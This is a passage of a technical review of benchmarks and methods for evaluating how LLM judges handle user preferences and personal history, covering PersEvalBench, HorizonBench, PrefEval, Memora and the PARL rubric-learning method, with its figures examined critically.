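To credit a response for leaving out a detail, a judge has to recognise when a true fact about the user is irrelevant to the request. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can do this. In one of its dialogues, a user with unpredictable working hours insists on a fully online degree course. After a conversation about something else, the user mentions a new, regular evening shift and agrees that hybrid courses, which include some classes in person, are now fine. Later the user asks for recommendations.

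One response ranks the local university first. The other considers only online courses, citing the user's words. The user did say they wanted only online courses, but later changed their mind in less forceful terms. A judge that only searches the history for support will therefore find it for the second response.

A preference can also be current and still not apply. It may belong to someone else, as when a user once asked for a nut-free cake for a nephew. It may hold only in one role, as with another PersEvalBench user, who never refunds bookings at the holiday home she lets out. That rule has no bearing on her question about a restaurant's cancellation policy. Or it may be a mild wish, such as seeing a female doctor "if possible", that shouldn't delay an urgent appointment. The opposite mistake is to ignore a fact because it came up in a different context. A parent who mentions a strict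 5:30 daycare pickup while planning work still has to make that pickup when the car breaks down at 4:15.

### Fixing the right answer before writing the dialogue

For each scenario, Liu and colleagues first decide how much influence each piece of user information should have on the response. They label it IGNORE if it should have none, SUPPORT if it may guide the response, and DOMINATE if the response must satisfy it. In the degree example, the hybrid preference gets DOMINATE and the online-only requirement gets IGNORE.

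Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes the dialogue and two responses. One response follows the assigned roles and the other makes a single planned error. The two should otherwise be equally accurate, relevant and complete, so that general quality doesn't reveal which one is correct. The researchers produce each error by controlling what the prompt contains. For a complete omission, the prompt includes only the final request, and for an outdated preference, it presents the old preference as current.

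The benchmark has 403 such scenarios. In 174 the user returns to an earlier task, in 166 information from one task should carry over to another, and in 63 the response should ignore information that looks relevant. The judge reads the dialogue and one response, then answers RIGHT, UNDER (the response gives applicable information too little influence) or OVER (it uses information that shouldn't apply, or gives it too much influence). The wrong responses contain nine types of error:

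| Family | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-personalisation | Complete omission | Recommends a gym's snack bar for a child with a severe peanut allergy |
| | Partial omission | Suggests gifts that work with Android but exceed the $80 budget |
| | Explicit violation | Recommends a fixed-time programme to a nurse on rotating shifts |
| Over-personalisation | Irrelevant use | Brings a rule about avoiding tribute bands into a choice of restaurant |
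| | Scope leakage | Applies the host's refund policy to her question as a diner |
| | Unsupported inference | Assumes a tight party budget because the user once skipped a trip |
| Misapplied information | Outdated use | Considers only online courses after the user accepted hybrid ones |
| | Over-dominance | Puts the wish for a female doctor ahead of urgency |
| | Underweighting | Mentions the daycare pickup, then suggests doing several other tasks first |

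Misapplied-information errors give one fact too little influence and another too much, so either UNDER or OVER counts as recognising them.

Graduate students checked 100 of the wrong responses and found the intended error in 88. The researchers rewrote the other 12. If the remaining 303 have the same fault rate, about 36 lack the error their label describes, so even a perfect judge would look slightly unreliable.

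Two other students assigned roles without seeing the benchmark's. They agreed with each other in 70.0% of cases, and after they resolved their disagreements, 86.3% of their roles matched the benchmark's. How much weight a preference deserves is therefore partly a matter of opinion, even in dialogues written to make that weight clear.

### Recognising errors without raising false alarms

Liu and colleagues report the share of wrong responses for which the judge gives an accepted error verdict (error recognition) and the share of right responses that it calls wrong (false alarms). They tested five judges but withheld the individual results for one, Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because half of the responses are right.

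| Judge | Errors recognised | False alarms | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 24.6% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 12.2% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 10.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Always answers OVER | 67.7% | 100% | 34% |
| Always answers RIGHT | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A program that always answers OVER recognises more errors than any of the four judges. Of the 403 wrong responses, 151 are over-personalised, 122 misapply information and 130 are under-personalised. OVER is an accepted verdict for the first two groups, so the program scores (151 + 122)/403 = 67.7%. A program that always answers UNDER would score 62.5%, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2. Both programs would also call every good response wrong, so a recognition rate means little without the false alarm rate.

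Judges were better at recognising errors about clear boundaries, such as whose preference it was or whether it was still current, than errors of degree. GLM-5 recognised 69.6% of boundary errors and 58.7% of errors about how strong a preference was or whether it should carry over. The hardest type was over-dominance, where every fact in the response is true and relevant and only the priorities are wrong. No reported judge recognised it more than 43% of the time.

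### People and judges miss different errors

Two of the students also did the judges' task on 100 scenarios, with the same dialogues and one response at a time.

| | Under-personalisation (36) | Over-personalisation (40) | Misapplied information (24) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
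| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |
| People (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |

Both people recognised 34 of the 36 under-personalised responses, while the best reported judge recognised 23. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The people's advantage on misapplied information is less certain because they judged those responses in a separate batch and could have guessed which kind of error to look for.

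The people did worse than Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on over-personalisation. Kimi K2.5 also raised almost five times as many false alarms as the people did, so some of its lead may come from flagging responses more readily. The people may also have been more tolerant than the benchmark's designers. For example, a remark comparing choosing a restaurant to avoiding tribute bands is odd, but a reader could reasonably consider it harmless. The users are invented, so nobody can ask them whether they would mind.

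When judges missed under-personalisation, they often labelled it as over-personalisation instead. Across all five judges, 26.6% of verdicts on under-personalised responses were OVER. Some of these responses also contained an over-personalisation error, but the rate was still 21.1% after Liu and colleagues removed every response in which either annotator had found one. They also read the judges' explanations for all 173 reversed verdicts and found that each cited something real from the history but misjudged whether, where or how strongly it applied.

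The response to the nurse shows how this could happen. It recommends a structured programme with fixed times, which the nurse can't attend. A judge might answer OVER, concluding that the assistant had assumed the nurse likes structure, when it had ignored the nurse's rotating shifts.

The direction matters because the two faults need opposite repairs. A developer who sees many UNDER verdicts would make the assistant rely more on the user's history, and one who sees many OVER verdicts would make it rely less. If the verdicts are reversed, the developer could reduce the use of history in an assistant that already uses too little of it.

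### Why highlighting the evidence barely helps

When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant turns within the full dialogue, the four reported judges recognised only 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors, which suggests that they had not simply overlooked those turns. When the judges saw those turns alone, false alarms averaged 24.0%, compared with 12.5% for the highlighted full dialogue. The researchers examined 50 of these false alarms and traced 78% of them to the missing conversation, without which a detail the user had supplied could look invented.

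In another test, on 50 scenarios, they deleted the turns that expressed the applicable preference. False alarms rose from 12.4% to 67.6%, but error recognition fell only from 64.4% to 60.8%. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed little. So a judge can recognise most of these errors without the information that makes them errors, perhaps by objecting to any personal detail it can't trace. The history mainly helps it accept good responses. An evaluator that reads only excerpts or a summary of the history could therefore penalise an assistant for personalising well.

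Structured prompts mostly changed how readily judges objected. When a judge had to list the relevant evidence before giving a verdict, it recognised more errors but also raised more false alarms. Another prompt had the judge fill in a table of each preference's owner, scope, current status and strength, and assign IGNORE, SUPPORT or DOMINATE. With this prompt, all four judges recognised fewer errors and generally raised fewer false alarms. Qwen3-32B did benefit from listing the evidence first, which raised its error recognition from 32.0% to 42.4% and its false alarms only from 2.5% to 6.0%.

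Written criteria also helped little in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study with real users, where explicit rules about when to use a memory raised the judge's accuracy only from 58.1% to 59.6%.

### Scoring one response and comparing two

Liu and colleagues also tried pointwise and pairwise judging with the same five judges. When the judges rated each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriately it used the history, the right response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% were ties. In pairwise judging, they chose the right response 89.0% of the time, and they made the same choice in 90.5% of pairs when the order was swapped.

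The 26-point gap exaggerates how much worse pointwise scoring is than pairwise judging, because nearly all of the pointwise failures were ties. Pointwise scores ranked the wrong response higher in only about 1% of pairs. Breaking the ties at random would raise the pointwise figure to 63.0 + 35.9/2 = 81%, eight points below pairwise judging.

Coarse scoring causes the same problem outside personalisation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of response pairs tied. When asked to compare the responses directly, the judge detected some of the differences that its scores had missed.

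A direct comparison is easier partly because the differences between the responses show the judge what to check. When one response recommends a hybrid course and the other recommends only online study, the judge can see that the format is in dispute and look for the user's latest statement about it. A judge that reads only the online-study response lacks this cue, so it may stop searching once it finds the user's emphatic requirement for online study in the history.

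The judge's task is also easier because each pair contains one right and one wrong response that differ in little else. Suppose two real assistants each use the history correctly in 80% of their answers, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so only 32% of pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other 68%, a forced choice reflects something other than correct use of the history or picks the lesser of two errors.

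Judges make such choices even with little basis for them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of responses differed by just 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners in direct comparisons, but it often changed its choice when asked again about responses it had scored almost equally.

The 89.0% is therefore evidence that judges can tell a right use of the history from a wrong one when they see both. It doesn't measure how often a judge would catch an error in a live conversation, where there is only one response. It also can't reveal reversed verdicts, because a pairwise choice doesn't specify whether the losing response used too much of the history or too little.

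### Preferences that change over months

PersEvalBench's dialogues are synthetic and average 27 turns, far shorter than the history of someone who has used an assistant for months. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six-month histories for 360 invented users, averaging about 4,300 turns each. One user likes the assistant to reply with probing questions, but starts to prefer direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. The conversation about her promotion doesn't mention the new preference, though later ones may. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the best of five responses, one of which fits her old preference. *HorizonBench* was designed to test assistants, but judges and reward models also have to rank responses for a user.

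The best of the 25 models in the main test chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance were possible because the researchers kept only questions that were answered incorrectly in all five of the other test runs, which left out the history. Newer models' scores varied widely on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%.

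Li and colleagues conclude that models recall what users said but fail to update what they infer about them. Part of the evidence for this is weak. Average accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty has another source. Wrong answers matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. That excess came almost entirely from questions generated by one model, o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two generators, which supplied more than three-quarters of the questions. In a separate test with shorter histories, the figure was higher, at 47.7%.

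A more direct experiment used the sample of 200 questions. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, which supports the claim that models have trouble inferring a change. But GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong, so it also had trouble matching a stated preference to the right response.

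Evidence of a change is also hard to find. A keyword search for turns similar to the question retrieved the conversation about the life event 18.5% of the time, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size (22.1%). A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about being respected or liked. An evaluator that searches a long history for passages resembling the request could easily miss the event that changed the answer.

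A judge can't assume that every major event changes what the user wants. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure rises to 69.6% if shifts of one or two points also count. Some of this movement is probably inconsistent rating. Events that participants postponed or cancelled could have shown how much ratings drift when nothing happens, but the analysis left them out. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people's preferences may change at a different rate.

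Tests need cases in which the old preference still holds, because otherwise a system could score well by always following the latest statement. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases to catch systems that discard earlier decisions too readily.

The reason a user's preference changed can determine which situations the change applies to. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a multiple-choice benchmark with histories of up to 60 sessions. Its wrong options rely on outdated or irrelevant facts, and one of its seven question types tests recall of why a preference changed. In one example, a fan of Italian food switches to other dishes because of a gluten allergy, then mentions visiting an Italian restaurant. A fitting reply asks about the allergy and supposes that there was gluten-free pizza.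 A judge that had recorded only "no longer likes Italian food" might mark that reply wrong.

Some preferences fade without any event or statement. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang and colleagues tested whether systems notice that a short-term preference has expired. The best system scored 79.9% but used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. *STALE* (2026) tests the related case where a later remark invalidates an earlier memory even though nothing in the history links the two.

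### When the judge already has the answer

Many benchmarks report reliable judges because the judge does not have to decide which parts of a user's history apply. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote the questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, which means the preference always applies.

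PrefEval's judge makes four yes-or-no checks: whether the response violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is helpful. Manual checks of 200 evaluations found errors in 5%. That is a good result for checking a response against a known preference, but the judge doesn't have to decide whether the user still dislikes jazz or is planning a trip for someone else. The main test keeps preferences fixed. In a side experiment, models followed the later of two preferences more reliably when the two conflicted than when they were unrelated.

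*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes preferences that change, but its judge prompt identifies the older and newer preferences and states that the newer one is correct, so the judge only has to check which one the response followed.

The Memora benchmark, from Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, gives its judges separate criteria for what a response must include and what outdated information it must leave out. The score is:

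score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of required information that the response includes, F is the share of outdated information that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated information. If a question has three facts to include and one to leave out, λ is 0.25. A response that includes all four facts gets 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, whereas a test that checked only for required facts would give it full marks. Even 0.75 may be generous, since one outdated detail can ruin an answer. A restaurant list that matches the user's budget and taste in food is of little use if the restaurants are in the city the user used to live in.

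With these criteria, the judges agreed with people 88.3% of the time. The longest histories average almost 2,000 sessions, but the judges don't read them because the criteria come from a simulator's record of every change. A real user's history has no such record, so an evaluator would first have to work out the criteria from the conversations.

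## Learning a user's criteria from the history

A language model can try to work out a user's criteria by reading the history. From ten of someone's film reviews, it might infer that a fitting review uses contractions, runs sentences together and judges a film by how entertaining it is. These criteria form the user's rubric, and the score S is again the share of its m criteria that a response meets:

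S = (1/m) × Σ I(y meets rⱼ)

Here I is 1 if response y meets criterion rⱼ and 0 if it doesn't.

### Why separate criteria might help

A judge that gives one overall score has to work out what the user likes, decide how much each preference matters and rate the response all at once. Fluent writing can raise the score at any of these steps, whoever the user is. General quality is less likely to affect the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a review uses contractions. Scoring each criterion separately also shows where a response lost marks, so a developer or the user can find and delete a mistaken criterion.

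A simple average treats all of a user's criteria as equally important. Suppose a user wants a travel plan that stays within budget, includes vegetarian restaurants, avoids early starts and has an informal tone. A plan that fails only on budget scores 0.75, and so does one that fails only on tone. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), a method for grading long answers against a model answer, gives its scoring points different weights and allows half marks. If the budget had a weight of 5 and the other criteria 1 each, the plan that fails on budget would score 3/8 (0.38) and the one that fails on tone 7/8 (0.88). But an evaluator would also have to infer these weights from the history.

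With four criteria, S can also take only five values, so many responses will tie, as they did when judges rated responses from 1 to 5.

### Where earlier methods got their criteria

An early step was to separate personal fit from other qualities. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked a language model which of two texts was more fluent, which was more relevant, and which was more likely to share an author with the user's earlier texts. Their method, AuPEL, uses the last choice as its measure of personalisation. When one text was the user's own and the other came from the model T5 XXL, AuPEL correctly identified the user's text about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for trained human raters. These figures measure accuracy in identifying authorship. They don't show that AuPEL agrees with anyone's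 preferences, and the raters weren't the users.

*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) used the target users' own ratings. Its evaluator, PerSE, is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Given three of a person's film reviews with their scores, and a plot summary of another film, it predicts the person's score for that film. For reviewers outside the training data, the predictions had a Kendall correlation of 0.293 with the real scores, compared with 0.253 for GPT-4. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.293 would mean that about 65% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.253 about 63%.

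Predicting each reviewer's past average gave 0.230. That average doesn't depend on the film, so much of PerSE's success may come from telling generous reviewers from harsh ones. The highest achievable score is also low, because the reviewers had watched the films and PerSE had only a summary with the names changed. In another test, people had chosen between two stories on aspects such as surprise and the quality of the ending. PerSE predicted 60.2% of these choices correctly from one earlier example, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4.

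PREF, the method of Fu and colleagues, produces a list of criteria that someone could reuse, whereas PerSE explains its scores but doesn't produce such a list. In PREF, a language model lists what any good answer to the question should contain. It then reorders the list for the user, adds anything missing, and scores the answers against the result. Personalising the list keeps most of the general criteria. GPT-4.1 Mini added only 153 criteria to 1,986 general ones, and about a quarter of the additions were things to avoid, such as an ingredient the user dislikes.

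On 200 multiple-choice questions from PrefEval, PREF ranked the right answer first in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. But PREF receives the relevant preference in its prompt, so this result doesn't test whether it can find one in a history. Fu and colleagues collected no new human ratings. Their closest check on the criteria used PrefEval's written explanations of why each answer is right. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the order of criteria based on the user's preference had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with the order based on the explanation. With Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.47.

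Criteria can also come from the user's account of what they need. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) is a benchmark of questions about subjects such as entertainment, lifestyle and society. Each asker had also written a longer explanation of their question, and the criteria are the needs mentioned in that explanation. Such an explanation is better evidence of what someone wants to read than their writing style is, but it is available only when the user has written one.

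*ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) instead takes its criteria from a reference text. A language model splits the reference and the response into small points of content and style, then matches them. The paper reports a 7.2% relative improvement over earlier metrics in agreement with human judgments, and people rated the method's explanations 4.7 out of 5. *MIRROR* (2026) scores texts in a similar way, measuring how much of the reference's content the response includes, how much of the response's content the reference supports, and how well the styles match. This approach makes a comparison with a reference easier to interpret, but it can't score a response unless the user has written their own answer to the same request.

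### How PARL proposes and filters criteria

PARL (Preference-Aware Rubric Learning), by Qiu and colleagues, needs only the user's earlier texts and the tasks that prompted them. It defines a good rubric by three principles. Representativeness means the criteria cover the range of preferences in the history. User-consistency means they hold across the user's texts rather than describe just one. Discriminativeness means they separate the user's real writing from good but generic model output.

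To make the rubric representative, a language model called the proposer reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and writes ten criteria. Its prompt requires each criterion to be specific enough for a yes-or-no answer and to apply to any future topic. The criteria should also cover different aspects of the writing, such as structure, vocabulary and tone. The prompt's examples include a reviewer who divides each review into sections with headings in capitals and a Reddit user who often starts sentences with a lower-case letter.

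A judge then checks every criterion against the texts the proposer has just read. PARL keeps a criterion only if the share of texts that meet it reaches a threshold, which can be as high as 100%. This removes criteria that the proposer invented or based on a single text.

The strictest threshold also removes real habits. If a user does something in 90% of their texts, the chance that all ten texts show it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, assuming the texts are independent. A criterion that almost anyone's writing would meet, such as using the first person in a review, is much more likely to pass, so filtering alone favours generic criteria.

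### Training the proposer against imitations

Qiu and colleagues train the proposer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more probable, to make the criteria more discriminating. The judge uses the proposed rubric to score a text by the user that the proposer wasn't given, along with five imitations of it by different personalised and generic systems. During training, each criterion contributes the judge's probability of answering "yes", so S can take any value between 0 and 1.

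The reward depends on a quantity called the margin product:

Γ = σ(20 × (S_user − S₁)) × … × σ(20 × (S_user − S₅))

S_user is the score of the user's real text, and S₁ to S₅ are the scores of the imitations. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so a tie gives 0.5 and a lead of 0.1 for the user's text gives 0.88. Because Γ multiplies the results, one imitation that scores higher than the real text can make the reward low even if the other four score badly.

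There are two versions of the reward:

PARL-A: reward = 10 × C × S_user × Γ

PARL-B: reward = 10 × C × Γ

C is 0.5 if the rubric has one criterion left after filtering and 1 if it has two or more. PARL-A also rewards the proposer for criteria that the user's text clearly meets, while PARL-B considers only the lead over the imitations. With two imitations instead of five, and at least two criteria in each rubric, the rewards work out as follows:

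| Rubric | User's text | Imitation 1 | Imitation 2 | Γ | PARL-A reward | PARL-B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the user and separates the texts | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Separates the texts but fits less well | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Every text meets it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One imitation beats the user's text | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

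For each history, the proposer writes five rubrics. Training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so.

The imitations are essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded only a high score for the user's text, in a version they call PARL-0, the proposer learned to write criteria that nearly any text would meet. On Amazon reviews, all ten criteria survived the filter for practically every user, and both the users' own reviews and generic ones passed 100% of the time.

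Encouraging longer rubrics didn't help either. When C increased with each extra criterion, up to ten, the average rubric on Amazon reviews grew from 4.0 to 6.6 criteria, but the best imitation system then passed slightly more often than the users themselves.

### How well the learned criteria separate real texts from imitations

The main test uses the most recent text by each of 2,242 Amazon reviewers, 2,452 Reddit users and 827 headline writers. A text passes only if it meets every criterion in the user's rubric, which is stricter than requiring a high S. The margin is the pass rate of the users' own texts minus the pass rate of the best of seven rival systems. Coverage is the share of users with at least one criterion left after filtering.

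| Proposer | Amazon margin | Amazon coverage | Reddit margin | Reddit coverage | Headline margin | Headline coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | 0.001 | 49.1% | −0.007 | 75.0% | −0.012 | 66.9% |
| Untrained 235B model | 0.007 | 84.6% | 0.004 | 81.5% | −0.022 | 87.1% |
| PARL-0 | 0.000 | 100.0% | −0.031 | 100.0% | −0.001 | 100.0% |
| PARL-A | 0.026 | 99.3% | 0.078 | 99.9% | 0.018 | 99.0% |
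| PARL-B | 0.003 | 99.5% | 0.036 | 99.4% | 0.054 | 100.0% |

The clearest gain from PARL's training is in coverage. Before training, the proposer (Qwen3-8B) produced no usable criteria for half of the Amazon reviewers. After training, it produced a rubric for almost every user, with about four criteria on average.

The margins are small. A margin of 0.026 means that 93.1% of users' real Amazon reviews passed, compared with 90.5% of the best imitator's. The difference is smaller if texts get credit for each criterion they meet, as in the formula for S. Users' real reviews met 97.7% of the criteria and the best imitator's met 96.9%. On Reddit the figures were 95.4% and 93.6%. With about four criteria per user, a real text and a good imitation will usually get the same S.

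Results for the other systems are more encouraging. These are the pass rates with PARL-A's rubrics:

| Source of the text | Amazon | Reddit | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Model fine-tuned on users' texts, then trained to match their wording | 90.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on users' texts | 87.7% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Model trained only to match users' wording | 83.2% | 26.8% | 49.6% |
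| Model prompted with some of the user's texts | 32.5% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Model with no information about the user | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separate a user's review from a generic one. With the untrained 8B proposer, 54.8% of generic Amazon reviews passed, twice as many as with PARL-A. The small margins might therefore mean that the best imitations are very good, since those systems learned from thousands of real texts, or that the rubrics miss differences the user would notice. We can't tell which from these results because nobody asked the users.

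The headline lead of 1.8 percentage points is also statistically fragile. It amounts to about 15 of the 827 writers, and the standard error would be about 1.9 points if the two pass rates came from separate groups of people. Comparing two texts for the same person should be more precise, and Qiu and colleagues mark the result as significant. But they repeated each evaluation five times and don't specify whether their test treats users or repeated runs as the sample. Repeated runs measure how consistent the judge is, not whether the lead would hold for other writers.

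Of the two versions of the reward, PARL-A has the larger margin on reviews and Reddit posts, while PARL-B does on headlines. A developer with a new kind of text would have to try both.

### What the filter's circularity does to the results

The filter checks criteria against the same texts that suggested them, so passing it is weak evidence that a criterion describes a lasting preference. A criterion that holds for only 74% of everything a user writes would still hold for all ten texts about 5% of the time. With ten proposed criteria per user and thousands of users, some will pass by chance.

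The main test is an independent check because it uses a newer text that was not used to write or filter the rubric. Nearly all of the criteria (97.7%) still held for users' next Amazon reviews. The rate for the untrained 8B proposer was 94.5%, with fewer criteria per user. Criteria that fit only by chance therefore don't seem to be a serious problem for reviews, though a generic criterion would also hold for the next text.

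When Qiu and colleagues removed the filter, the Amazon margin fell from 0.026 to 0.011 and coverage fell from 99.3% to 90.5%. The margin also shrank with less history, from 0.019 with eight earlier texts to 0.002 with five and −0.007 with two. PARL therefore needs roughly eight to ten texts of the same kind to distinguish a user's review from the best imitation, which makes it unsuitable for new users.

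The researchers also took the proposer trained on book, film and television reviews and tested it on new users who had reviewed CDs and vinyl. Its rubrics still separated the users' reviews from the models' versions, so it hadn't just memorised facts about the users it was trained on.

### Whether the gain comes from separate criteria or from training

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave an ordinary LLM judge the same history and had it rate each text from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the user's preferences. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which also checks PARL's criteria. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews but failed on the other two tasks. On Reddit, it gave the output of some generic systems higher average scores than the users' own posts, and on headlines its scores showed no clear pattern.

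The improvement over an overall score came with training, since the untrained proposers also used separate criteria and did little better. Even the 235B model's rubrics had margins of only 0.007 on reviews and 0.004 on Reddit posts, and on headlines the best imitator passed more often than the users.

PARL's proposer was trained on thousands of comparisons between real texts and imitations, whereas the overall judge had no such training. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would use a judge trained to give the user's text a higher overall score than the same imitations, much as developers train reward models. If that judge did as well as PARL, separate criteria would still be easier to inspect and correct, but they wouldn't be more accurate.

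The two methods also had slightly different tasks. The overall judge assessed how well a text matched the user's preferences, and it could reasonably have scored a tidy post above the user's own rambling one. The researchers count that as an error because they treat the user's text as the right answer. AuPEL's question about who wrote the text would have suited this test better.

### Recognising the user or recognising a human

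PARL's training always contrasts a text by a person with texts by a language model. The proposer could earn a high reward by listing signs of human writing, such as loose punctuation, slang and abrupt endings. The filter wouldn't remove these criteria if the user's texts met them. The resulting rubric would give a high score to any text that sounded human, even if it sounded nothing like the user.

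An example in the paper shows how hard it is to tell the difference. The rubric for one Amazon user has criteria for casual language with contractions, for loose run-on sentences, and for judging films by entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families. The user's review of *Justice League* is chatty and complains about people who disliked the film. The model's version is a neat paragraph about an engaging story, a strong cast and well-choreographed action. The user's review clearly meets the first two criteria better than the model's, but so would many other people's reviews. The third criterion is more distinctive, yet the user's review doesn't mention pacing or families.

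The choice of rivals adds to the concern, because five of the seven systems in the main test also supplied the imitations for training. The proposer had therefore already learned to tell their output from real texts. Systems in an appendix that the proposer hadn't trained against also passed less often than the users did, with the best of them passing 86.7% of the time on Amazon reviews. But the main generator throughout is Qwen3-8B, so a criterion that detects patterns typical of that model's text could count against all of these systems. Testing the rubrics on text from an unrelated model would show whether they depend on those patterns.

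In the Reddit results, the model trained only to match users' wording had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the fine-tuned one (0.343 against 0.326) but passed PARL-A's rubrics far less often (26.8% against 76.0%). Fine-tuning on real posts teaches a model to write both more like particular users and less like a machine, so the difference in pass rates could come from either effect or both.

One result counts against the simplest form of the objection. When the proposer worked without a history, users' real Amazon reviews passed 95.3% of the time, 1.8 percentage points less often than the best imitator's. If universal signs of human writing were enough to beat the best imitator, the proposer could have listed them without reading the user's history. But it isn't clear whether the researchers retrained the proposer for this condition or just removed the history from a trained one, which would be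 a weaker test. History could also help the proposer choose which signs of human writing to list, since careful and careless writers differ from a machine in different ways.

The study lacks a control that uses real texts by other users. A researcher could apply one Amazon reviewer's rubric to other people's reviews of the same products. Suppose the user's own reviews pass 93% of the time. If other people's reviews pass 90% of the time, the rubric mostly identifies human-written reviews, whereas a pass rate of 30% would suggest it has captured something about this user. The test would be easy to run because the datasets already contain thousands of real texts, but Qiu and colleagues don't report one. They do show that PARL's criteria vary more in meaning than those of the untrained models, as personal criteria should, but this doesn't test whether each rubric fits its own user better than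 it fits others.

AuPEL has a control of this kind, although it changes the history and not the text under test. Wang and colleagues had the same model write two texts for each request, one based on the target user's history and the other on a stranger's. Both were machine-written, so AuPEL couldn't choose between them by detecting a machine. These are the results for the text based on the right history:

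| AuPEL's choice | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to be by the user | 68.3% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| More fluent | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| More relevant | 56.2% | 41.3% | 2.5% |

The right history made a large difference to the authorship choice and much less to the other two, so AuPEL detects something specific to the user. It detects more in some kinds of text than in others, with win rates ranging from 57% for Reddit posts to 83% for emails.

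AuPEL's authorship choices may partly reflect the subject of a text. In a companion test, Wang and colleagues kept the right user's history but replaced the title or opening that the model had to write from with one from another case. AuPEL chose the unaltered text over the altered one by 68.2% to 27.8%, rejecting the altered text almost as often as it had rejected text written with a stranger's history. Wang and colleagues suggest that titles and openings contain some of the author's style, but AuPEL may also have responded to the unfamiliar subject. PARL requires criteria to apply to any topic, which should protect it better from this confusion. A test with other people's reviews of the same product would show whether it does.

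Even a rubric that passed that test would describe how someone writes, which may not be how they like to be answered.

### Preferences that the method cannot represent

User-consistency suits stable writing habits, but many of the preferences an assistant should follow are not stable habits of this kind, and some apply only in certain situations. A user with a nut allergy needs recipes without nuts, but most of their messages have nothing to do with food. PARL's prompt excludes such criteria by requiring every criterion to fit any future topic. If the proposer wrote one about nuts anyway, the judge would have to decide whether an email about train times met it.

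Other preferences change. Suppose a user used to write long reviews but now writes two-line ones, so that six of the last ten are short. With the threshold at 100%, a criterion for short reviews fails on the four older texts, and a criterion for long reviews fails on the six newer ones. The filter removes both, so the rubric has no criterion for length, although anyone reading the texts in order would notice the change. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that PARL treats preferences as fixed and that inconsistent users remain difficult.

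A version of PARL for chat histories would need to record when each criterion applies and when the evidence for it appeared. It would also need a different source of right answers, because PARL trains on texts that the user wrote for each task, and a chat history rarely contains these.

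## Tests that separate personal fit from general quality

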